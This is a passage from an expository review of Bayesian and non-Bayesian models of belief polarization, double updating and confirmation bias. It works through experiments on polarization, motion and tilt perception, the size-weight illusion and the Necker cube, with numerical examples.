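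If the evidence depends only on whether the claim is true, the two people must agree on which way it points, so they cannot move apart. They cannot move towards each other from opposite sides either. Many psychologists had assumed that converging was sometimes rational and diverging never was, but Jern and colleagues show that for a yes-or-no claim any diagram that allows one also allows the other. (On a scale, by contrast, readers who start at 0 and 1 and then see a measurement of 0.5 do move towards each other in the basic model.)

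The same evidence can move two people's beliefs in opposite directions if a third quantity affects the evidence other than through the claim. Jern and colleagues apply this to the 1979 experiment, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study that found a deterrent effect and one that did not, and then reported that their views had hardened. The third quantity is whether most experts believe in deterrence. If the experts are right, each study has a 90% chance of getting the right answer. If they are wrong, their bias lowers that chance to 50%. Contradictory results are therefore more likely when the experts are wrong.

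Suppose Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime and 80% sure that most experts disagree with her. Bob is 80% sure that it does not deter crime and also 80% sure that most experts disagree with him. When Alice sees the two contradictory studies, she concludes that the experts are probably wrong, which supports her own view, and her belief in deterrence rises from 80% to 88%. Bob reasons the same way, and his belief in deterrence falls from 20% to 12%. If they read the study against deterrence first, it lowers both beliefs, to 67% and 7%. The second study then raises both, but only Alice's ends above where it started.

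Alice and Bob can't both be right about the experts, and the explanation works only if people on each side think expert opinion is against them. Jern and colleagues argue that the 1979 data cannot rule out this reasoning, but they do not claim that the participants used it.

In *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003), the physicist E. T. Jaynes asked why reports of a person guessing hidden cards correctly far more often than chance would predict do not convince most scientists of telepathy. He answered that cheating or error could also explain the results. If deception was more probable than telepathy beforehand and explains the figures equally well, it remains more probable afterwards, however impressive the figures are.

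For example, suppose a reader gives telepathy one chance in a million and deception one in a thousand, and the results are a billion times more probable under either than under luck. The results practically rule out luck, but deception remains a thousand times more probable than telepathy. The reader's belief in telepathy rises to about one in a thousand, and a longer run of correct guesses cannot raise it further. That would take evidence that separates telepathy from deception, such as correct guesses under stricter controls.

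The same set-up can also produce polarization. Suppose the score is nearly perfect, and that a cheat would certainly achieve it, a real telepath would do so one time in ten, and luck never would. A sceptic who initially gave deception a probability of 20% and telepathy 1% now gives telepathy 0.5%. A believer who initially gave deception 1% and telepathy 50% now gives telepathy 83%. The two agree about how cheats and telepaths would perform, but after seeing the score, the sceptic concludes that the experiment was dishonest, while the believer still thinks it was probably honest.

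Jern and colleagues checked that such cases do not depend on carefully chosen numbers. They assigned random probabilities to the three kinds of diagram that allow polarization, 20,000 times in each simulation, and the two people's beliefs moved apart in about 5% to 12% of cases.

### An experiment on rational polarization

To test whether people reason this way, Jern and colleagues gave 417 online participants a medical problem with invented diseases. A patient had one of four diseases, two in an "allozedic" class and two in a "hypozedic" class, and participants judged which class was more likely. They saw a chart of how common each disease was, then two contradictory test results.

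In the paper's example, the two hypozedic diseases have probabilities of 40% and 25%, and the two allozedic ones 30% and 5%, so a doctor starts out 65% sure that the disease is hypozedic. Each test indicates the true disease 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time. When two tests indicate diseases from different classes, the doctor's confidence that the disease is hypozedic can rise or fall, depending on which diseases they indicate. If they indicate the 40% and 5% diseases, the second result is probably wrong, and confidence should rise to 82%. If they indicate the 25% and 30% diseases, it should fall to 50%.

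The participants saw a more lopsided chart. A control group saw test results that named only the class, which should have left their confidence unchanged. Some participants also had to choose which test was more likely to be accurate. Of those who had to choose, 43% became more certain when they should have, compared with 22% of the control group, and 63% became less certain when they should have. Participants who didn't have to choose differed from the control group in the same directions, but when they should have become more certain, their most common response (40%) was to become less certain.

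Participants' responses therefore depended on how the test results fitted the chart. A fixed habit of either defending one's first answer or moderating after conflicting news would have produced the same response in every group. But many individuals still moved the wrong way, and the experiment counted only the direction of each change, not its size. Participants had also learned their prior beliefs from a chart a moment earlier and had no reason to care about them. The result makes rational polarization psychologically plausible, but it doesn't establish that people who argue about the death penalty polarize for the same reason.

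This approach also has the problem of flexibility, because a researcher who can add an unmeasured third quantity can make many cases of beliefs moving in opposite directions look rational after the fact. Jern and colleagues reply that some patterns remain irrational whatever one adds, such as a gambler who grows surer that a roulette wheel favours red after every spin, whether the ball lands on red, black or green. This violates the martingale property, which rules out expecting to become more confident whatever happens.

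### Models that depart from Bayes' rule

Gerber and Green's partisan counts only a fraction of unwelcome news because of wishes, so even someone with no prior opinion can be biased in this model. In the earlier example, the partisan who halved every +1 ended up at −0.25. An opponent who halved every −1 would end up at +0.25, and neither result depends on where the person began. If the two started at −1 and +1, they would move closer together, and if they both started at 0, they would move apart. Convergence between two groups therefore doesn't prove that they read the evidence fairly.

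In Rabin and Schrag's *First Impressions Matter* (1999), the misreading depends instead on what a person already believes. According to Fryer, Harms and Jackson's *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (2017), the person in this model receives a series of noisy signals about which of two states is true and, with a fixed probability, misreads any signal that goes against their current belief. They then update as if they had read every signal correctly.

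Suppose each signal is right with probability p, and someone who wrongly believes in A rather than B misreads a share q of the signals for B as signals for A. They then perceive a signal for B with probability p(1 − q). If this is less than one half, which happens when q is greater than 1 − 1/(2p), most of the signals they perceive support A, and more evidence tends to entrench their mistake. The threshold for q is 25% if signals are right two times in three, and about 44% if they are right nine times in ten.

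Rabin and Schrag's model doesn't explain why people misread signals. Fryer and colleagues propose that they do so because they have to interpret unclear signals as they arrive and later remember only the interpretation. In their model a clear signal is either a, which favours state A, or b, which favours state B. An unclear signal, ab, could be either. Unclear signals are equally common in both states, so they have no bearing on which state is true, and someone with a perfect memory would ignore them. But a person who currently leans towards A will interpret each ab as an a, remember it as an a, and later count it as evidence for A. This is double updating, because the person uses their belief in A to interpret the signal and then updates that belief on the interpretation.

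In the sequence a, b, ab, ab, a, ab, b, b, the clear items are two a's and three b's, so the evidence slightly favours B. A reader who leans towards A stores each ambiguous ab as an a, which makes five a's and three b's. If each clear item is right two times in three, every a doubles the odds of A and every b halves them. The table compares this reader with one who leans equally strongly towards B and stores two a's and six b's.

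| Reader | Belief in A before | After, by Bayes' rule | After double updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards A | 75% | 60% | 92% |
| Leans towards B | 25% | 14% | 2% |

Both Bayesian readers become less confident in A. The double updaters polarize, and the one who leans towards A wrongly becomes more confident in it.

Order also matters, which it never does for a Bayesian who treats the items as independent. If the same eight items arrive with the three b's first, then the three unclear items and then the two a's, the reader who began at 75% switches sides before the unclear items appear. The reader then stores all three as b's and ends at 16% instead of 92%.

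The bias can be permanent. Two double updaters who lean in opposite directions and see the same endless sequence may each become certain of their own side if the share of unclear items is greater than 1 − 1/(2p), the same threshold as in Rabin and Schrag's model. The probability of this approaches one as the share of unclear items approaches one. A Bayesian with full memory would learn the truth from the same sequence.

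Fryer and colleagues also apply double updating to the normal model. The reader first shifts each measurement towards the current belief, then averages the result with that belief. If the prior and the measurement are equally precise, a reader who believes 0 and sees 1 interprets it as 0.5 and moves to 0.25, whereas a Bayesian would move to 0.5. Later measurements have less and less effect because the reader's confidence grows as if each measurement had counted in full. In this example, as the number of measurements grows without limit, the weight on the prior approaches a half, and the weights on the first three measurements approach a sixth, a twelfth and a twentieth. With probability one, beliefs converge to a wrong value.

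In this version, the bias is permanent but does not cause polarization. Two readers who start at 0 and 1 and see the same measurements always end half a unit apart. Whether double updating polarizes people therefore depends on whether they sort unclear items into categories or adjust them along a scale.

Double updating is sometimes close to the best a person can do. Fryer and colleagues imagine a parent who must decide in each unclear situation whether to step in, gets no feedback for years, and remembers only what they did. Acting on the current belief gives the best chance of handling today's situation well. This rule is nearly optimal if the parent cares mainly about the near future or is already almost certain which approach to parenting is right. A very patient parent would do better to decide unclear cases by coin toss for a long initial period, so that the guesses cancel out in memory,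 and only then follow the resulting belief. The result assumes that the parent can't remember which cases were unclear, so it doesn't apply to someone who can keep a written record of them.

In their own experiment with written summaries, Fryer and colleagues found patterns consistent with double updating. They concede that no experiment can rule out Bayesian reasoning, because participants might hold prior beliefs about a wider set of possibilities that would justify whatever they did.

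### Trapped priors

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who wrote the polar bear essay, described a similar process informally in *Trapped Priors As A Basic Problem Of Rationality* (2021). A prior is trapped when it shapes experience so strongly that the person no longer sees contrary experiences as contrary. In his main example, a person with a phobia of dogs expects them to be terrifying, so meeting a calm dog feels terrifying, and the person takes this as further proof. Alexander suggests that political beliefs can become trapped in the same way.

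Bayes' rule does not produce this result by itself. The Bayesian estimate lies between the prior and the measurement, so a calm dog should make the next dog seem slightly less frightening, however strong the fear. The prior can get stuck only if the person treats an experience already coloured by the prior as fresh evidence, which is called double updating. In the normal-distribution version of Fryer and colleagues' model, if the prior is a hundred times as precise as a single encounter, a Bayesian would be halfway to the truth after a hundred encounters, but a double updater would never get more than about 1% of the way. Even then, calm dogs would not make the fear worse unless the person sorted encounters into "bad" and "fine" and filed the unclear ones under "bad", or the panic itself counted as an injury.

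A belief may also fail to change for simpler reasons. Someone with a phobia may avoid dogs and so gather no evidence. Someone whose politics never change may have a very firm prior, or may distrust sources that disagree with them. The remedy depends on the cause. More encounters would help someone who avoids dogs or has a firm prior, but would do little for someone who double updates, who needs unambiguous encounters.

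### Can people rationally predict their own polarization?

In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that Bayesian accounts such as Jern and colleagues' leave out something important, which is that people can often predict which way their own views will go. In these accounts, an outsider can predict that two people will move apart, but the two people can't expect it themselves. This is because of the martingale property, which requires a person's present belief to equal the average of the beliefs they expect to have later. Dorst's standard example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 was choosing between Oxford and Harvard for graduate study. Most students at Oxford accepted a distinction in the philosophy of language that most at Harvard rejected. Cohen had no opinion yet, but could tell that his choice of university would probably decide whether he came to accept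 it. If he expected that, his present belief violated the martingale property.

Dorst rejects the usual conclusion that Cohen expected to become irrational, because he thinks it relies on a hidden assumption that rational people always know how confident their evidence entitles them to be. The martingale property holds under that assumption. Dorst calls evidence ambiguous when people cannot know this, which is a narrower meaning than being noisy or having two readings. He counts a change of belief as rational if the person can expect it to make their beliefs more accurate and their decisions better, or at least no worse. He proves that when evidence is ambiguous in his sense, changes that are rational by this standard can violate the martingale property.

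His example is a word puzzle. A fair coin decides whether a string of letters and blanks can be completed to make an English word, as the string for "planet" can with its L and N missing. Haley has seven seconds to look. Suppose that half the time there is no word, a quarter of the time there is a word and she finds it, and a quarter of the time there is a word and she misses it. In the standard Bayesian treatment, finding a word takes her to 100% and failing takes her to 1/3, so her average belief is

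1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2

and the martingale property holds. Dorst suggests that a string with a missed word may still look faintly word-like, and that Haley should respond by going to 2/3 instead of 1/3, even though she can't be sure that she has noticed anything. Her average is then

1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 0.58

She can expect her confidence to rise, even though this way of responding is at least as accurate as the standard one, and sometimes more accurate. She can expect the rise because finding a word is easier to interpret than not finding one.

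A critic can object that Haley could infer the answer from her own confidence. If she ends at 2/3 only when there is a word, then noticing that she is at 2/3 should make her certain there is one. Dorst replies that she may know how confident she is without knowing whether she ought to be that confident. The central dispute is whether careful reasoners can always work out what their evidence supports. If they can, the word-like impression is just another piece of ordinary evidence, and the martingale property holds again.

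Dorst tested the effect by giving one group puzzles that could be solved only if a coin had landed heads, and another group puzzles that could be solved only if it had landed tails. After four coins, average confidence in heads was 57.7% in the first group and 36.3% in the second. To check whether people were just underreacting to weak evidence, he gave others draws from urns, which also provided strong evidence one way and weak evidence the other, but where it was clear how to respond. The gap between groups was smaller with the urns, by somewhere between 7 and 23 points.

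These averages fit Dorst's theory, but they also fit an ordinary mistake, which is that people underestimate their own skill. If people found three-quarters of the words but thought they found only half, their estimates would drop to 1/3 after each failure, which is the correct response given that belief. Their average would be 3/8 × 1 + 5/8 × 1/3, which is also 0.58. The urn results don't rule this out, because nobody has to estimate their own skill in that task.

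A small average rise isn't enough to explain Cohen's case, since he could be fairly confident that his belief would change a lot. Dorst produces a large, predictable change by repeating the puzzle with many coins. Haley starts out 50% confident that more than half of the coins landed heads. Her average confidence in heads then drifts to about 58%, so she becomes nearly certain that more than half did. But she could predict this, and at the start she would not want her later self to decide bets on the question, so the whole sequence fails Dorst's original test of rationality. He relaxes the test to require only that each step be expected to improve accuracy on the question she cares about, and he lets her forget the letters after each puzzle. He admits that some readers will not accept these changes.

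Dorst's account of biased assimilation has the same structure. People look harder for flaws in studies that contradict them. The philosopher Thomas Kelly defended this as a sensible use of limited time, but only for people who don't realize they are doing it. Those who do realize should lower their confidence whenever a hard search turns up nothing. Dorst replies that searching for a flaw is like searching for a word, because failing to find one leaves a person unsure what to conclude. People are also better at finding flaws in arguments against their own views, so at each moment they may expect that search to improve their accuracy most. He accepts that someone choosing a policy for life would expect to be more accurate if they examined both sides equally. A person who can foresee the drift can adopt such a policy, which weakens the claim that the drift is rational for them.

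In *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026) also defend a preference for sources that favour what a person already believes, but their argument does not violate the martingale property. They ask which source gives a person the best chance of choosing correctly between two hypotheses. They use quantum probability, which can describe sources whose answers have no joint probability distribution. In their model, the best source is neutral when the hypotheses are equally likely, and closer to the favoured hypothesis when the person is more confident.

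In the model's main example, a person who is 90% sure should pick a source that will agree with them about 98% of the time. Agreement raises their confidence only to 92%, but disagreement cuts it to 8%, so their expected confidence is still 90%. A source that usually agrees is worth consulting in this model because its rare disagreement is so informative. Someone who reads a sympathetic newspaper but explains away the one article that goes against them loses that benefit. The model covers only the choice of source, and it is an open question whether real newspapers differ in the way its mathematics requires.

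## Perception experiments with simple images

Researchers need to know both the prior and the noise to choose between these models, and experiments with simple images come closest to providing both. Over hundreds of trials, participants learn which tilts, colours or directions of motion are common, often without being told. The experimenter can add noise by showing an image briefly or by lowering its contrast, the difference between its light and dark parts. One person can give thousands of responses, enough to measure both the bias and the spread of their answers.

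### The speed of faint motion

The best-known case is the slow-speed prior, which people bring to the experiment and which Bowers and Davis criticized for lack of direct evidence. It explains why moving things look slower at low contrast. In its favour, *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* reports that the same prior, a normal distribution centred on zero speed, also reproduces several illusions about the direction in which lines, rhombuses and overlapping gratings (patterns of stripes) seem to move.

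With a prior mean of zero, the basic model becomes

perceived speed = measured speed × σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ²)

Suppose the fraction is 0.95 for bold stripes and 0.80 for faint ones. Stripes moving at 2 degrees of visual angle per second then seem to move at 1.9 if bold and 1.6 if faint. At 12 degrees per second, the perceived speeds are 11.4 and 9.6. The faint stripes look 16% slower than the bold ones in both cases, so if noise depends only on contrast, the percentage slowing should be the same at every speed.

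Sotiropoulos, Seitz and Seriès (2014), in *Contrast dependency and prior expectations in human speed perception*, asked people to compare the speeds of two gratings shown at the same time. At contrasts of 3% to 15%, perceived speed was reduced less for gratings moving at 8 and 12 degrees per second than for slower ones. A Bayesian model with a normally distributed prior favouring slow speeds, and noise that depends only on contrast, doesn't predict this difference. Either the prior falls off more gradually than a normal distribution, or the noise depends on speed as well. Both changes keep the slow prior, but each gives the modeller more to adjust.

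*But Still It Moves* (2020) argues instead that people have learned how speed and contrast go together in natural images and use contrast itself as a clue to speed. An experimenter can test the two explanations by making motion harder to read without changing its contrast. The motion should then look slower if people have a slow prior, but not if they are relying on contrast. Evidence from hearing favours a more general slow prior. In *Hearing in slow-motion*, Senna, Parise and Ernst (2015) found that people also underestimate the speed of unreliable moving sounds, which have no visual contrast.

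Brain recordings don't settle the question. *Foggy perception slows us down* (2012) points out that some neurons tuned to fast motion respond strongly to slow motion when contrast is low, so one would expect faint objects to look faster. Researchers can reconcile this with what people report by assuming a bias towards slow speeds whenever total activity is low, but that assumption amounts to the slow prior.

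### Priors that people learn in the laboratory

Experimenters avoid having to work with an unmeasured prior by teaching people one. In *Autistic traits, but not schizotypy, predict increased weighting of sensory information*, Karvelis, Seitz and colleagues (2018) showed 83 people faint clouds of moving dots. Two directions, 64 degrees apart, came up more often than others. On each trial, participants turned a bar to match the direction they saw, then reported whether there had been any dots. Their estimates leaned towards the two common directions and varied less around them (a standard deviation of 11.9 degrees, against 13.8 elsewhere). They also detected the dots 76% of the time when the motion was in a common direction, compared with 67% for other directions.

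The variability of people's estimates helps to distinguish a weak prior from precise senses. Both reduce bias toward the prior, but a weaker prior makes estimates more variable, while more precise senses make them less variable if the senses are already more precise than the prior. In this experiment, people with more autistic traits gave less variable estimates. Their estimates also seemed less biased, but that link was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In the fitted model, the difference came from more precise senses, and priors did not detectably vary with autistic traits.

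*Environmental dynamics shape perceptual decision bias* (Charlton, Młynarski and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people also keep track of when a prior applies. Twelve people judged whether a small striped patch, shown for half a second, tilted clockwise or anticlockwise from vertical. "Clockwise" was correct on 50%, 70% or 30% of trials, depending on which of three contexts applied. The colour of a mark at the centre of the screen indicated the context, but nobody told participants this. The colour always matched the context for six people, and matched it on 80% of trials for the other six. The context changed on about 6% of trials in training and about 43% in the test phase that followed.

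When the colour is 80% reliable, an ideal observer has to infer the context. Suppose that wrong colours are split evenly between the other two contexts, and that the observer uses only the colours. If changes are rare, an observer who is 96% sure of the old context will give the new one only a 29% chance after its colour first appears. This rises to 77% after the second appearance and 96% after the third, so the pull of the new context should grow over the first few trials. A long run of one colour makes the observer 99% sure of the context when changes are rare, but only about 90% sure when they are frequent, so the pull should be stronger when changes are rare.

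People's judgements followed this pattern. Charlton and colleagues measured bias in units of each person's uncertainty about tilt. At the end of training, the median bias was 1.08 for people with the reliable colour and 0.26 for the others. In the test phase, these medians fell to 0.31 and roughly zero, and the bias fell for all 11 people in the comparison. Among people with the reliable colour, the bias was also larger for low-contrast patches. Ten trials after a change of context, the bias had grown by a median of 0.11 degrees at high contrast and 0.16 degrees at low contrast, even after the researchers removed the influence of each person's previous answer.

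How much participants leaned doesn't fit an ideal observer, though. Even when the colour was fully reliable, they leaned less just after a change and in the less stable setting, which an ideal observer would have no reason to do. With the 80% reliable colour, an ideal observer would still lean somewhat in the test phase, but participants showed no consistent lean. They behaved roughly like Bayesians who trusted the colour too little, perhaps because they sometimes forgot what it meant. Someone who averaged the last few trials would also have weak priors when contexts change quickly. Because the unstable phase always came second, practice or fatigue may account for part of the drop.

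### Confirmation bias within a single second

A Bayesian reaches the same conclusion whatever order independent pieces of evidence arrive in, but people in perception experiments sometimes give more weight to early evidence and sometimes to late evidence. In *A confirmation bias in perceptual decision-making due to hierarchical approximate inference*, Lange, Chattoraj and colleagues (2021) propose a model that predicts which they will favor.

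Suppose a person sees ten images in quick succession and must decide whether they mostly tilt left or right. The model separates the image on the screen, the tilt the visual system assigns to it, and the person's overall answer. It processes each image in four steps.

1. The current belief about the answer becomes a prior for the tilt of the next image.
2. The visual system combines this prior with the image to estimate the tilt.
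3. The decision system uses the estimate to update the belief about the answer. The estimate already contains the prior, so the decision system has to take the prior out again first.
4. The updated belief becomes the prior for the following image.

An exact reasoner would do the third step perfectly and show no bias, but in the model the brain can only approximate it. In one version, the visual system represents the possible tilts with a few random samples (five in the main simulations), and the decision system gives less weight to samples that the prior favoured. This would remove the prior completely if there were unlimited samples, but with only a few, part of the prior remains and counts again as evidence. This double updating comes from limited computation rather than limited memory.

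The bias depends on how often the images match the answer. In an extreme case, where the decision system doesn't remove the prior at all, a person might be 80% sure that the answer is "left" and then see an uninformative image. If 90% of images match the answer, the person expects a left tilt with a probability of 74% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). Treating this 74% as new evidence raises their confidence from 80% to 90%. If only 60% of images match the answer, that probability is 56%, and confidence rises to 81%.

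The task can be equally hard when the images are blurry but most match the answer, and when every tilt is clear but barely more than half match. Lange and colleagues predicted a strong confirmation bias, with extra weight on early images, for the blurry images and little or none for the clear ones. They also assumed that people gradually forget earlier images, which shifts weight towards the later ones when the confirmation bias is weak.

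To test this, the researchers showed 12 people sequences of ten images, each lasting 83 milliseconds. In one condition, nine in ten images on average tilted in the direction of the correct answer, but noise obscured the tilts. In the other, the tilts were clear but split almost evenly, such as six to four. All 12 gave relatively more weight to early images in the noisy condition than in the clear one, and the difference was statistically significant for nine of them individually.

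The main rival explanation is that people stop paying attention once they are sure enough. This would also favour early images, because images after the stopping point would count for nothing. Lange and colleagues fitted a model in which people could both stop early and amplify what they already believed. Taking out the amplification removed about 99% of the advantage of early images in the blurry condition, while taking out early stopping removed about 18%. (The two figures add up to more than 100% because the processes interact.)

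This result is strong evidence against early stopping as the main cause. It is less direct evidence that the amplification involves the visual system. Lange and colleagues infer that involvement because two equally difficult conditions produced different biases, which models based only on the total strength of the evidence would not predict.

### How a decision affects the next estimate

Committing to an answer can also bias how people read evidence they have already seen. In an experiment by Jazayeri and Movshon that Stocker and Simoncelli analyse, people watched moving dots and decided whether the overall motion was to the left or right of a reference mark. On a random 30% of trials, they then had to estimate the exact direction. Their estimates were biased away from the mark, towards the side they had chosen, and the bias was larger when fewer of the dots moved together.

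In Stocker and Simoncelli's model, a person who has decided that the dots are moving to the right of the mark treats leftward directions as impossible when estimating the direction. An ideal observer would still consider both sides. Suppose the dots seem to move 2 degrees to the right of the mark, with noise of 10 degrees, and the range of possible directions is wide. The ideal observer's best estimate is 2 degrees, but a person who rules out everything to the left averages only the remaining directions and estimates almost 9 degrees. With noise of 3 degrees, that person's estimate is only 3.3 degrees.

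In a second test, people had to decide whether the dots moved towards the mark or in the opposite direction, and their later estimates showed no significant bias. The model also predicts this, because ruling out motion in the opposite direction barely changes which directions near the mark are plausible.

Stocker and Simoncelli suggest that people accept some error to stay consistent and to avoid keeping track of every possibility. They compare this to an experiment in which people rated kitchen appliances and then chose one of two that they had rated equally. When they rated the two again, they gave the chosen appliance a higher rating than before and the rejected one a lower rating.

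### Biases away from the prior

In all these experiments, judgements shift towards prior beliefs, but in the size-weight illusion they shift away from them. People expect a large object to be heavier than a small one, but when the two weigh the same, the smaller one feels heavier. According to *A mass-density model can account for the size-weight illusion* (2018), the illusion persists after people learn that the weights are equal, and after their hands have adjusted to lifting both objects with the right force. *Size, weight, and expectations* (2022) reports that long training can undo it, which suggests that the illusion depends on learned associations between size and weight.

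Peters, Ma and Shams (2016), in *The Size-Weight Illusion is not anti-Bayesian after all*, explain the illusion by adding density to the model. In their account, the person first considers whether the two objects are equally dense or one is denser, then uses the answer to judge their weights. When the objects weigh the same, the evidence favours the hypothesis that the smaller one is denser. The model associates that hypothesis with the smaller object also being heavier, so the person's judgement shifts towards the smaller object being heavier.

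Efficient coding is a more general explanation. The senses have limited capacity, so it is efficient to register common values more precisely than rare ones. For example, vertical and horizontal edges are more common than diagonal ones, and people judge tilts near vertical and horizontal more precisely. Their estimates are also biased away from these common directions.

Hahn and colleagues' formula for bias shows how this can happen. Its first term, 1/J times the slope of the log prior, pulls estimates towards common values. Its second, the slope of 1/J, pushes them towards values that the senses register less precisely. In the usual version of efficient coding, the smallest difference a person can detect is inversely proportional to the prior density p. This makes J proportional to p², so 1/J = k/p² for some constant k. Writing p′ for the slope of p gives

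pull towards common values = (k/p²) × (p′/p) = kp′/p³

push away from them = slope of k/p² = −2kp′/p³

total bias = −kp′/p³

The push is twice as strong as the pull, so estimates lean away from common values. If the senses are equally precise everywhere, the push disappears and only the pull remains. One Bayesian theory can therefore produce both kinds of bias. This might explain why priors learned in the laboratory attract judgements, since an hour or two of practice could change what people expect without changing how precisely they sense different values.

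*Weight illusions explained by efficient coding based on correlated natural statistics* (Bays, 2024) applies the idea to lifting. In a large sample of everyday objects, the logarithms of volume and mass correlated at 0.67. A large object that weighs little for its size is therefore unusual, and the senses register even lighter weights less precisely than heavier ones. The felt weight is then compatible with a wider range of lighter values than of heavier ones, which lowers the average estimate.

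The model was fitted to data from 30 people who had lifted pairs of cubes, and it reproduced the illusion, which grew stronger as the difference in size increased. But the fitted priors were much wider than the real distribution of objects. For objects of a given size, the typical standard deviation of log mass was 3.2 in the fitted priors and 0.36 in the sample of real objects. The fit therefore supports the general form of the explanation better than it supports the claim that people's priors match everyday objects.

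In *The size-weight illusion and beyond*, Pisu, Graf and Adams (2025) had 30 people lift pairs from a set of 15 cubes that varied in size, weight and density in small steps. The model of Peters and colleagues predicts that people will see two objects of nearly equal density as equally dense, which would reverse the illusion. Instead, the illusion appeared even at very small differences in density. Pisu and colleagues conclude that no existing model fits their data. Their own equation accounts for 98% of the variation in average judgements, but it only describes the pattern. In this equation, density affects perceived weight about three times as much when the two objects weigh nearly the same as when their weights are very different. The classic illusion may therefore be a poor guide to how people judge weight in general.

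This means that a strong expectation could in principle make a moderate relationship in the evidence look weaker. Bayesian models allow for this pattern and others, as well as a simple bias towards prior beliefs.

### Overcounting in the Necker cube

The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that people see alternately from above and from below, switching every few seconds. Most people see it from above more often. Leptourgos, Notredame and colleagues (2020), in *Circular inference in bistable perception*, used it to test whether people combine a prior with evidence as Bayes' rule requires. They varied the evidence by adding shading that favoured one view, and the prior by telling some participants, correctly, that most people see the cube from above and telling others the opposite. A third group heard neither statement, and a fourth saw a tilted cube for which people have no built-in preference.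 The analysis covered 55 people, who reported their current view whenever they heard a tone.

Shading had a larger effect on people who had heard the false statement than on those who had heard the true one or had seen the tilted cube. This departs from Bayes' rule, under which the same shading should multiply the odds of seeing the cube from above by the same amount in every group.

Leptourgos and colleagues explain this with circular inference, in which signals loop between higher and lower levels of the brain's visual system, so the brain counts both the prior and the evidence more than once. In the simplest case, with no prior and complete trust in the evidence, the evidence counts three times in their equation. Shading that should make one view twice as likely as the other would then make it eight times as likely. Double updating repeats only the prior.

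The circular model fitted better than two Bayesian models, even after a penalty for its complexity, and leaving out any one participant did not change this result. However, the researchers could fit it only to group averages, because each person heard only one kind of statement, and they had to assume that the loop was absent for the tilted cube. In some alternative versions of the comparison, the circular model fitted only slightly better. The experiment is stronger evidence against simple Bayesian combination than for the circular model.

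### Seeing or judging

Firestone and Scholl argue that beliefs and wishes do not change what people see. Their criticisms of the B/13 experiment carry less weight against experiments like these, which control the image closely and don't depend on wishes. But a learned prior may still affect only the answers people give, rather than what they see.

Researchers can test whether expectations change perception or decisions by varying when people learn the prior. *How Do Expectations Change Behavior?* (Jabar and Fougnie, 2022) describes an experiment by Bang and Rahnev in which people judged the average tilt of a series of patterns. A hint had the same effect whether it came before or after the patterns, which suggests that expectations changed people's decisions rather than what they saw.

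Jabar and Fougnie showed people four coloured patches for a tenth of a second and, two seconds later, asked them to pick the colour of one patch from a wheel. A chart of the colours likely on that trial appeared before the patches, when people answered, at both times or not at all. The table gives results from 80 people in their largest experiment. Its second column measures the scatter in people's answers after allowing for their lean towards the likely colours.

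| When the chart appeared | Lean towards the expected colour | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 5.2° | 24.8° |
| Before the patches | 8.2° | 21.7° |
| With the answer | 8.2° | 21.3° |
| Both times | 9.0° | 19.9° |

A chart shown only after the patches had disappeared biased answers toward the expected colour as much as one shown beforehand. Showing a chart both before and after made answers more precise than showing one only after, but did not reliably increase the bias. Precision also improved for colours far from the expected one, so the improvement did not come only from people guessing the expected colour.

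Most of the bias therefore arises after people have seen the patches. This is consistent with the Bayesian model, because a reasoner who remembers a measurement and how uncertain it was can apply the prior later. The small gain in precision suggests that expectations also affect how people take in the image. But Jabar and Fougnie think attention to colour may be responsible, and Firestone and Scholl would not count an effect of attention as a change in seeing itself.

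People who disagree with Firestone and Scholl can point to brain recordings. Jabar and Fougnie cite an earlier experiment in which the brain responded differently to common and rare tilts within a tenth of a second, and others in which sounds that predicted an image changed activity in the visual cortex. They also cite a study that found no effect on early responses. A change in brain activity would not by itself show that the image looked different to the person.

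Karvelis and colleagues have more direct evidence. On some trials they showed no dots, but participants sometimes reported seeing dots anyway. When they did, they were about 1.6 times as likely as expected by chance to have set the bar close to one of the common directions. When they correctly answered that there had been no dots, their bar settings showed no such clustering. A fixed habit of choosing familiar directions would have affected both kinds of trial. But participants set the bar before they answered whether they had seen dots, so someone who had just set it to a familiar direction may have been more inclined to answer yes, much as people in Jazayeri and Movshon's experiment stuck to their first decision.

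People also have beliefs about how well they can see, and these affect the likelihood rather than the prior. *Beliefs about Perception Shape Perceptual Inference* (Mazor, Moran and Press) reports three experiments, each with about 250 people, who decided whether a letter was present in flickering noise. Black dots or bars hid part of the display. Not seeing a letter is good evidence that it is absent when the display is clear, but weaker evidence when part of the display is hidden.

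In the model, a detector fires at any given moment with a probability of 20% if the letter is present and 5% if it is absent. Each silent moment therefore favours absence by 0.95/0.80, or 1.19. If bars cut both probabilities by 40%, to 12% and 3%, each silent moment favours absence by only 0.97/0.88, or 1.10. Ten silent moments favour absence by 5.6 to 1 in the clear display but only 2.6 to 1 behind the bars. A viewer who ignored the bars would give silence the same weight in both displays, and would report fewer letters that weren't there when the bars were present, because the bars also hide noise that might look like a letter.

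When the bars covered whole rows, people more often reported a letter that wasn't there when more of the display was hidden (15% of trials instead of 13% in one experiment, and 23% instead of 19% in another). They were also less confident when they correctly reported that there was no letter. So on average, people took account of how well they could see. But among 20 people who completed hundreds of trials, a model that left out the bars best fitted the responses of six. Mazor and colleagues suggest that some participants may have answered whether they saw a letter (the sample question) rather than whether one was there (the world question), even though the instructions asked about the letter itself.

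### From learned images to beliefs about guns and medicine

Several of these processes could affect how people read a graph or a study. Jabar and Fougnie's result implies that a graph's topic could bias a reader's estimate even if the reader learned the topic only after the graph had disappeared. Jazayeri and Movshon's result implies that readers who first decide whether two things are related may then give a more extreme estimate of how strongly they are related. Lange and colleagues expect their model to apply to slower kinds of reasoning too. If they are right, confirmation bias should be strongest when people find individual studies hard to interpret but assume that any sound study would give the right answer. It should be weaker when each study is clear but people expect sound studies to disagree. Experiments with graphs and studies could test these predictions.

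The size of these effects does not carry over to beliefs about topics such as gun laws. In Charlton and colleagues' experiment, people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and they could adjust their prior when the context changed. People rarely get that kind of feedback on their beliefs about gun laws, which they form from news, friends and a few memorable cases. Participants in the laboratory also had no reason to suspect that the images were meant to persuade them.

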